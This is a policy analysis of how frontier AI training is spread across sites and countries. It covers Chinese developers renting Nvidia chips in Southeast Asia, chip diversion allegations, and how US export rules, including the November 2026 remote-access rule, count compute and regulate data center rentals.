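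Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at frontier scale, but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade. The largest collaborative computing project to date is Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 4% of the computation used to train Grok 4. A network with as much money invested in equipment as Bitcoin's could train a model larger than Grok 4, but its members would need a reason to buy AI chips and contribute them.

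### Whether frontier training will stay at single sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that training at a single site would remain the norm for the next two years. It expected the largest run at the end of that period to need the equivalent of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and it expected Microsoft's planned Fairwater data center to have room for twice as many. Companies could therefore keep making their runs larger without splitting them between sites.

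Developers also have reasons to prefer one site. With several sites, the links between them can fail, and engineers have more machinery to coordinate. Developers also have to get permits and find skilled workers for each site. A large campus is a safer investment because it can use any training method that works across distant sites, and it might also be able to use future methods that need too much communication to work across them.

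Electricity is the main reason to split a training run across data centers. In the United States, a request for a grid connection of 200 megawatts or more can take over four and a half years to process. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers, who would be easier to replace if an AI company went bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to use linked sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

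A year later, the prediction seems to be holding. Reddy wrote in November 2026 that developers normally train large models in one data center, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still attributes recent progress almost entirely to a few companies with huge centralized facilities. Douillard, who works on distributed training at Google, says tightly connected clusters are highly effective for today's best models. According to the newsletter Data Center Richness, Google's method is likely to supplement giant clusters rather than replace them. This evidence is fairly weak, since developers seldom publish where they train their models. If Gemini 2.5 is typical, "a single site" may also mean several buildings.

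In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The chips that generate the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't need to exchange updates as often. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, companies could spread more of the work over distant sites. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told the publication Transformer that reinforcement learning is still poorly understood.

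### What a split run means for oversight

Suppose the hypothetical developer from country B splits its training between data centers in country A and a new country, E. A and E each have a territorial claim over the part of the training done on their soil, and the claims of B, C and D don't change, so the developer faces claims from five governments instead of four.

Each host government would have some power over the run. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, which the host might demand to inspect. With ordinary synchronization, either host could stop the whole run by closing its site, until the developer rearranged the run. Decoupled DiLoCo makes closing a site less effective, because the other site could continue alone, though more slowly. Neither host would see the whole run from its own territory, so they would need to share information or get it from the developer.

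Spreading hardware over many sites could weaken rules that depend on the size of a single site. American export rules on linked data centers already address this problem. A rule based on the total computation used to train a model wouldn't have this weakness, as long as somebody had to report the total.

Governments can also look at who owns the chips. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier run, even when they combine several sites. A government can track these companies' chip purchases wherever they install the chips, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. A frontier developer that splits its run over five countries would probably still own the chips or rent them from one of these companies.

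This approach works less well for internet runs, where hundreds of people may own the chips. But even Pluralis's open run had a single program that admitted new machines, and the company hosted the services that monitored the training. So a regulator could have found someone to question, though the run was far too small to reach a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP.

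## Chinese developers training models in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers already train whole models abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, whereas hardly any company has split a large training run between countries. Journalists have documented the Chinese developers' practice better than any other example of training moved abroad.

### The Financial Times report

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, makes Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes Doubao, the model behind one of China's most popular chatbots. The article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, describes a data center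 boom in Singapore and Malaysia driven by Chinese demand.

The central claim rests on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. An unnamed operator of a data center in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" for anyone who needs the best chips. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. The report does not specify which versions of Qwen and Doubao the two Chinese companies trained abroad.

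Chinese companies typically leased data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies. The owner's nationality mattered because American export rules at the time restricted who could receive the chips. Under a lease, the chips stayed in the foreign data center. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times in 2026 that companies can't import the chips, but they can export their data, train a model on it and import the result. Some customers buy computing time, while others install their own server cabinets in someone else's building.

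According to the two sources, offshore training increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. Foreign data centers remained available because the administration withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule before it took effect. The rule would have tightened controls on chip exports to about 120 countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The Financial Times therefore described the leases as compliant with American export controls.

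*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, still called such rentals "perfectly legal" in May 2026, even when the data center was in the United States. The American rule on remote access changed that in November.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had carried training data to Malaysia and processed it on rented Nvidia servers, apparently without breaking any law.

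### Other deals, and how much they add up to

Tan lists several other rentals. According to the Wall Street Journal, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

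ByteDance has also rented chips in Europe. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal with Nscale, a British cloud company, for chips in Norway. The official customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, so a regulator who read them would have had to find out separately who owned Spring.

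No public data show how much of Southeast Asia's data center capacity serves Chinese companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32% of the live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%.

The American think tank Institute for Progress, whose figures Garcia Herrero cites, estimates that rentals abroad make up 23% of China's AI computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of these rentals are in Southeast Asia, which would therefore supply about 15% of China's 2026 total.

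Two operators with Chinese ties, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of the ten. Garcia Herrero traces Bridge and DayOne's connection to China mainly to their business with ByteDance. DayOne also began as the international arm of the Chinese company GDS, which still owns 25% of it, according to Asia Times. The Financial Times' description of the owners as non-Chinese therefore oversimplifies the ownership of at least one large operator.

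Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a ByteDance loan of almost $30 billion, reportedly to pay for data centers in Southeast Asia. In 2026, Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok project that will add servers in the country, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

However, this spending can't be used to measure training. Alibaba and ByteDance also use data centers in the region to serve customers outside China, and Chen Jingwei, a data center expert quoted by Yicai Global, points to strong local demand from online shopping. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in the summer of 2026, but much of a cloud company's business is unrelated to training language models.

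### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips. The businesswoman Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became an approved Nvidia partner within four days. It later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, values Megaspeed's imports up to 2025 at $4.6 billion.

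American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, according to the American authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist. American exports to Megaspeed now need the department's approval, which it will probably refuse.

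The diversion is still an allegation. A blacklisting doesn't require a conviction, and both governments are still investigating. Singapore is looking only at whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had investigated Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution.

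Other evidence is suggestive. C4ADS found a network of owners behind Megaspeed who "may have ties" to China. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. Bloomberg's finding is more serious because the United States doesn't allow Blackwell exports to China, but Huang's link to the data center doesn't prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

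Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. It has also said that it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count could help settle the matter by showing whether Megaspeed still has all the chips it bought.

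### Renting chips and smuggling them

American law at the time allowed Megaspeed to keep its chips in Southeast Asia and rent them to Chinese companies, but not to ship restricted chips to China without a licence. Either way, a Chinese developer could have used the same hardware to train the same model.

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that were smuggled to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These quantities are tiny compared with the rental deals, but C4ADS counted only what appeared in public records and trade data, which smugglers try to stay out of.

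Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the total would be more than 7,300 chips, about three times as many as INF Tech used in Indonesia.

A government can more easily monitor a Chinese developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia than one that uses smuggled chips in Shanghai. Rented chips stay in a building that local officials can inspect, and the operator can end the contract. A developer that smuggles chips into China can train there without involving a foreign host.

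### What stayed in China

Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese law bars the big technology companies from moving private data out of the country. A developer adapting a model to a Chinese bank's customer records, for example, has to do that training in China. Wojtaszek's remark about exporting data is consistent with this rule if the exported data are mostly public text and other material the rule doesn't cover. A developer could then train a general model in Malaysia, bring it back as a file and adapt it to the bank's records in China. Adapting a model usually takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so the rule restricts the work that least needs foreign chips.

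DeepSeek, known for powerful models built at low cost, was the exception among the leading developers. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it trained its models in China, using a large cluster of Nvidia chips bought before the American bans. It was also working with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, which had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou.

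Switching to Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Software is part of the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

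Inference is easier than training to move to Chinese chips, and companies have increasingly moved it. In June 2026, ByteDance reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). A Chinese user may therefore get answers from a model that ByteDance trained on American chips abroad and runs on Chinese chips.

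Beijing has been pushing companies toward domestic chips, though accounts differ on how firmly. When the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, Chinese authorities asked the big technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. In *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*, Lee describes an order to stop using foreign hardware to develop models.

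Asia Times reports that Beijing wants data centers in China to prioritize domestic chips, and that many Chinese companies seek Nvidia chips overseas as a result. This pressure may have sent more training abroad. By 2026, a Chinese developer training in Malaysia could have been working around both Chinese industrial policy and American export controls.

### The shortage at home

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates how short of chips China is. It is one of the country's largest AI sites, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it had roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

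Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, meaning its Huawei chips are together as fast as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. When the Financial Times published its report, only one of the site's AI buildings was running, with about 19,000 H100 equivalents. Two more opened in May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

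The table compares these sites with the rented clusters. It assumes that a B200 is 2.25 times as fast as an H100, that all the Blackwell chips in Indonesia are B200s, and that each cluster spends 100 days on one training run at 40% of its top speed.

| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's rental in Norway | 4,500 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia | 5,200 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
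| Tencent's rental in Japan | 34,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |

Even if Huawei gave all of Horinger to one developer, a training run the size of Grok 4's (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) would take almost six months. The site probably serves many customers. Tencent's single contract in Japan provides more than 40% as much computing power as Horinger.

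The smaller rentals provide far less computing power than training a frontier model requires. Tan writes that INF Tech, for example, could use its chips to adapt a frontier model but would need far more to train a new one. But even INF Tech's cluster could pass 10^25 FLOP in about two months, so a start-up with a modest lease could train a model large enough to fall under some AI laws.

One site isn't enough to judge a whole country's computing power, since Chinese companies may have many medium-sized clusters. But chip production figures also suggest that China is behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

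China has plenty of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. Horinger's AI chips and other computing equipment use about 0.17 gigawatts. A Chinese developer that only needed power would have little reason to go to Malaysia.

### Why the developers went, and what they depended on

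If the Financial Times' sources are right, Alibaba and ByteDance were able to train some of the world's best models abroad, in data centers they didn't own and far from their headquarters and most of their users.

The timing suggests that Chinese developers went abroad for chips. Offshore training increased after an American chip restriction, and nobody in the report mentioned a change in safety rules. DeepSeek was subject to the same Chinese government but had its own stock of Nvidia chips, and it kept training in China. The rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Norway also have little in common except the hardware.

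Southeast Asia's light AI rules could attract developers who want to avoid oversight. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* notes that the region's shared guide to AI governance is voluntary, and that Singapore and Malaysia also rely on guidelines. It argues that China has used this regulatory ambiguity to get around American export restrictions. But those restrictions concern chips. Even if Malaysia had a binding law requiring safety tests for AI models, a Chinese company could still have rented Nvidia chips there as long as its models passed.

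Tan suggests a motive closer to avoiding oversight. American law let Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States too, and Tan thinks they mostly chose other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. This is plausible, though Tan offers it only as the most likely explanation. If Tan is right, the companies cared about who could watch them, but they were avoiding a rival government's spies rather than a safety regulator.

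The host countries had limited control over this business, even though the data centers were on their soil. After the United States announced its new licence requirements in November 2026, Nvidia told partners including Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily stop server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, an industry insider told Yicai Global. Lenders also delayed a loan extension for a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

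Operators could look for other customers or buy Chinese chips, but Huawei has few to spare. In September 2026, it shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). For now, the chip shortage that led Chinese developers to Southeast Asia also keeps the region's data centers dependent on American suppliers.

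## United States rules on chips and remote access abroad

Southeast Asia's data centers run mostly on American chips, so the United States can set conditions for them that the host countries would find hard to ignore. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped that rule four months later. In November 2026, the Trump administration issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, which is now in force.

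### How the rules count chips

Both rules measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the H100 works twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP stays the same. A cluster's TPP is the sum of the TPPs of its chips.

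The table converts the main figure in each rule into an equivalent number of H100s and includes three Chinese rentals for comparison. The last column assumes that the cluster spends 90 days on one training run, using 16-bit numbers and working at 40% of its top speed. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the result.

| | TPP | H100 equivalents | Training compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
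| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 12 million | 760 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| ByteDance's rental in Norway | 72 million | 4,500 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia | 83 million | 5,200 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tencent's rental in Japan | 540 million | 34,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Country cap in the AI Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

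BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Malaysia, fell in between. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), meant to last through 2027.

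Several provisions loosened the cap. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using the country's allowance, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double the cap. Companies that met certain security standards could get their own authorization. According to BIS guidance, chips bought under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allowance, but a company with a "national" authorization had a separate allowance in that country. Chips for a company with a "universal" authorization didn't count against the country's allowance.

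Universal authorization was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 allied countries, so it suited the big American cloud companies. In return, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

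BIS also added a control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless anyone could download the weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, even if it had trained the model abroad, provided the training used advanced chips that fell under American rules.

Together, these measures came closer than any other American rule to determining where frontier training happens. The caps limited what local companies in the middle group could build. The home-share requirement kept American cloud companies from moving most of their capacity abroad, and the control on weights applied to the finished model.

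The caps would still have allowed some large training runs in the middle group. A country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But a run the size of Grok 4's would have taken almost ten months, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has about 24 times that cluster's computing power. The rule would therefore have kept these countries some way behind the frontier, unless an authorized company built data centers there.

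BIS wanted to keep powerful chips and models from China and other rivals, and its conditions for companies covered physical and computer security. The rules did not depend on how carefully a developer tested its models. But if a government had later wanted to impose safety duties, most frontier AI development would have been in its own territory or an ally's.

### Why the Diffusion Rule was never enforced

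Many of the excluded countries were American allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so Germany could buy chips freely while Poland, Austria and Portugal faced caps on their purchases. The European Commission complained as soon as the rule came out. The caps were a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one, because goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market.

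American companies objected too. Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule in January 2025, and Microsoft asked the new administration to loosen it in February. They argued that countries with caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. This prediction looks weaker now, since Huawei has too few chips even for China. A country that wanted a large cluster would probably have had no other supplier. The companies could still be right about the longer term, since guaranteed foreign customers might have encouraged Chinese chipmakers to expand.

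Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration was responding to protests from industry, partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but gave few details, and for the next year and a half companies weren't sure which parts of the old rule still applied. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the old one and also removed the control on model weights.

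### How renting escaped the controls

The Diffusion Rule, which the administration later dropped, would have restricted some rentals. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the rule required buyers in the allied countries to certify for certain transactions that they wouldn't transfer chips outside the group, including by giving access through a cloud service. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

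The remaining rules governed exports, which usually means hardware, software or technology leaving the country. A customer who rents a chip over the internet receives the results of its calculations but not the chip itself. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A data center could therefore give a Chinese company remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to China.

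BIS narrowed this gap slightly in May 2025. It warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train a model for a Chinese customer and knew the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning didn't cover ordinary chatbots or models for banks.

In January 2026, BIS opened a legal route for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, agreeing to consider applications case by case. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more memory. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer also had to check its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

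As a result, a Chinese developer needed an American licence with several conditions to get H200s in Shanghai, but it could use the same chips in Malaysia by renting them.

Some members of Congress wanted to close the gap by changing the law. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026. The bill lapses unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

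### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS restricts rentals under existing law by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to deliver advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. The cloud service is still not an export, but the data center can't lawfully get or use the chips for that purpose without permission.

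Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center with 2,000 H100s, and a firm in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 of them.

The Malaysian operator first has to find out who the customer is. The rule covers a firm registered in Singapore if the firm or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Hong Kong counts as part of China. If the firm belongs to a group in Shenzhen, the operator has to treat it as Chinese.

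The next step is to add up the computing power. A thousand H100s have a TPP of 15.8 million, above the threshold of 12 million. If the firm rented only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million and the operator wouldn't need a licence for this customer.

It's less clear what happens if three unrelated Chinese firms rent 300 H100s each, which would exceed the threshold together but not individually. BIS refers to "companies" in the rule's summary, which suggests that it would count the rentals together, but to "an entity" in the explanation that follows, which suggests that it might count them separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how rentals are combined.

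The operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two buildings if they are "linked data centers", BIS's term for facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator has to count the computing power that Chinese customers use across all its linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

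The chips in the example came from a factory in Taiwan, and the servers containing them may have come from Malaysia. The United States still claims authority over the chips because their production depended on American technology. Export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small amount of American content, but BIS allows no such exemption here, so a covered chip stays covered after somebody builds it into a foreign server.

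If the Malaysian company bought the chips two years ago for local customers, switching them to a Chinese customer still needs a licence, because BIS counts the change as a new event. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the data center's owner, its operator or another company, must get the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Without this provision, an operator could buy chips for a Malaysian bank and rent them to a Chinese developer the following week.

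All this depends on "knowledge", which American export law defines broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data center operators to investigate their customers thoroughly, including the customers' indirect owners. An operator that rented out a thousand H100s without asking who owned the customer would therefore struggle to claim ignorance, though it might have a good defense if it had asked and received convincing false documents.

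The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a user sees next. BIS doesn't consider them the same kind of threat to national security. TikTok could therefore continue to use a large cluster in Thailand to select videos, but ByteDance would need a licence to train a language model or run a large chatbot service on the same cluster, since BIS wants to limit the computing power available for both training and running advanced models.

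If the operator needs a licence, BIS decides case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. But BIS says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, so it is unlikely to approve many large training clusters.

Data centers that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat works best against operators that want to keep buying newer chips.

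The rule may not cover chips located in the United States. BIS describes it as aimed at overseas data centers, and the licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas therefore seems to fall outside the rule.

### What a developer can still train below the threshold

A cluster just below 12 million TPP is too small to train a frontier model. At 40% of top speed, it would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

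A cluster of 760 H100s is still big enough for useful work. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model it released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The cluster could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model like V3 abroad without anyone needing a licence, though a model trained with that much computing would be far behind the best models of 2026.

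A developer could also rent many small clusters from different companies. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, it would need about 43 clusters, each just under the threshold. Training methods that tolerate slow connections between sites, such as DiLoCo, might make this possible, but the model would probably be worse than one trained in a single cluster.

It is uncertain how the law would treat such a run. Sites that exchange updates every few minutes are arguably working as one system, which would make them linked data centers. But the customer would have created the link, and each operator might see only its own part. To prove a violation, investigators would have to show that an operator knew about the others. Having 43 contracts would also increase the developer's chance of being noticed.

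### Licences for five countries

BIS now separately requires suppliers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it thinks chips are especially likely to reach China illegally from these countries. This requirement applies whoever the data center's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries and tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in the affected places.

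Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers meet certain reporting requirements. Stan describes the reports as monthly. Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, can therefore receive chips there more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, but it also serves a security purpose because the US government can question and punish a company in California more easily than one in Johor.

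The Diffusion Rule also favored American companies, but it required them to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. The new rule has no such limit. An American developer can train its largest model in Malaysia, and because BIS has repealed the control on model weights, the developer no longer needs a licence under that control to send the finished model elsewhere.

### Legal objections

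Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about earlier data center deals, in which Chinese companies used chips remotely before the new rule existed, "contestable". If BIS now treats some of those deals as violations, the operators have an obvious defense, because they could reasonably have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions that put cloud computing outside the export rules. BIS sees the new requirement as a "logical extension" of controls that already covered chip deliveries to companies headquartered in China.

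Wiley takes the middle view that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services but not abandoned it. A court might have to decide how far the 2018 law allows BIS to narrow that position. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by naming remote access in the statute, and its supporters can cite the old opinions as evidence that the law needs to change.

Johnson reports that BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comments, relying on its powers under the 2018 law. Agencies often reserve this kind of "interim final" rule for emergencies. Companies can send comments until January 19, 2027, and BIS can change the rule in response, but companies must comply in the meantime.

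BIS said that the rule was written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This doesn't make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it under its own authority, but it could make the rule harder to apply because the officials who have to interpret it didn't choose its wording.

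Companies in Malaysia didn't know what to do. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for better guidance on the licences. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also asked the United States to explain how the rule applies to data centers that provide services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Much of the rule is about such services, so his request suggests that the United States hadn't explained it well to one of the governments it most affects.

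### Objections from China and Malaysia

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction". The second phrase, which refers to a state applying its laws to conduct in other countries, describes the rule fairly well, because the United States is regulating a contract between, say, a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer. But China has claimed similar powers. In October 2025 it announced export controls on foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them the following month.

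China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the threat came days before a summit between President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. The ministry also said it wanted to resolve the dispute through consultation, so it may have been preparing to bargain.

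Malaysia's government chose to cooperate, at least in public. It has a lot to lose because data centers have brought the country nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after the rule came out, Johari said operators should comply. The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

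The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on December 1 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept American conditions on chips that American companies produce in Malaysia, but not conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing there and producing chips for their own market. He was talking about making chips, while the new rule mostly concerns buying and renting them. Malaysia could therefore defend a Chinese company's right to build a chip factory there and still help the United States stop a Chinese developer from renting Nvidia servers in the country.

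### Whether BIS can enforce it

On the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule because it lacked proper records of who was importing the chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for a list of the importers.

The list would help Malaysia find chips that companies had smuggled onward, because inspectors could visit each importer and count its chips. It would help less with rentals, because an importer's name doesn't reveal who uses its servers, and the users can change while the chips stay in place. To identify the users, officials would need the operators' customer records and would have to trace who owns each customer.

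Hiding ownership is probably the simplest way around the rule. An operator that checked the ownership of Spring, the official customer for the chips in Norway, could have found ByteDance behind it. A developer that wanted to hide could use a company whose real owners appear in no public register. Operators also have little commercial reason to investigate closely a customer who pays on time.

The size of the threshold makes this harder to get away with. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 760 of them cost about $13 million a year. An operator should be suspicious of a new company with no known business that wants to spend this much, and the operator can't safely ignore that suspicion under the legal definition of knowledge.

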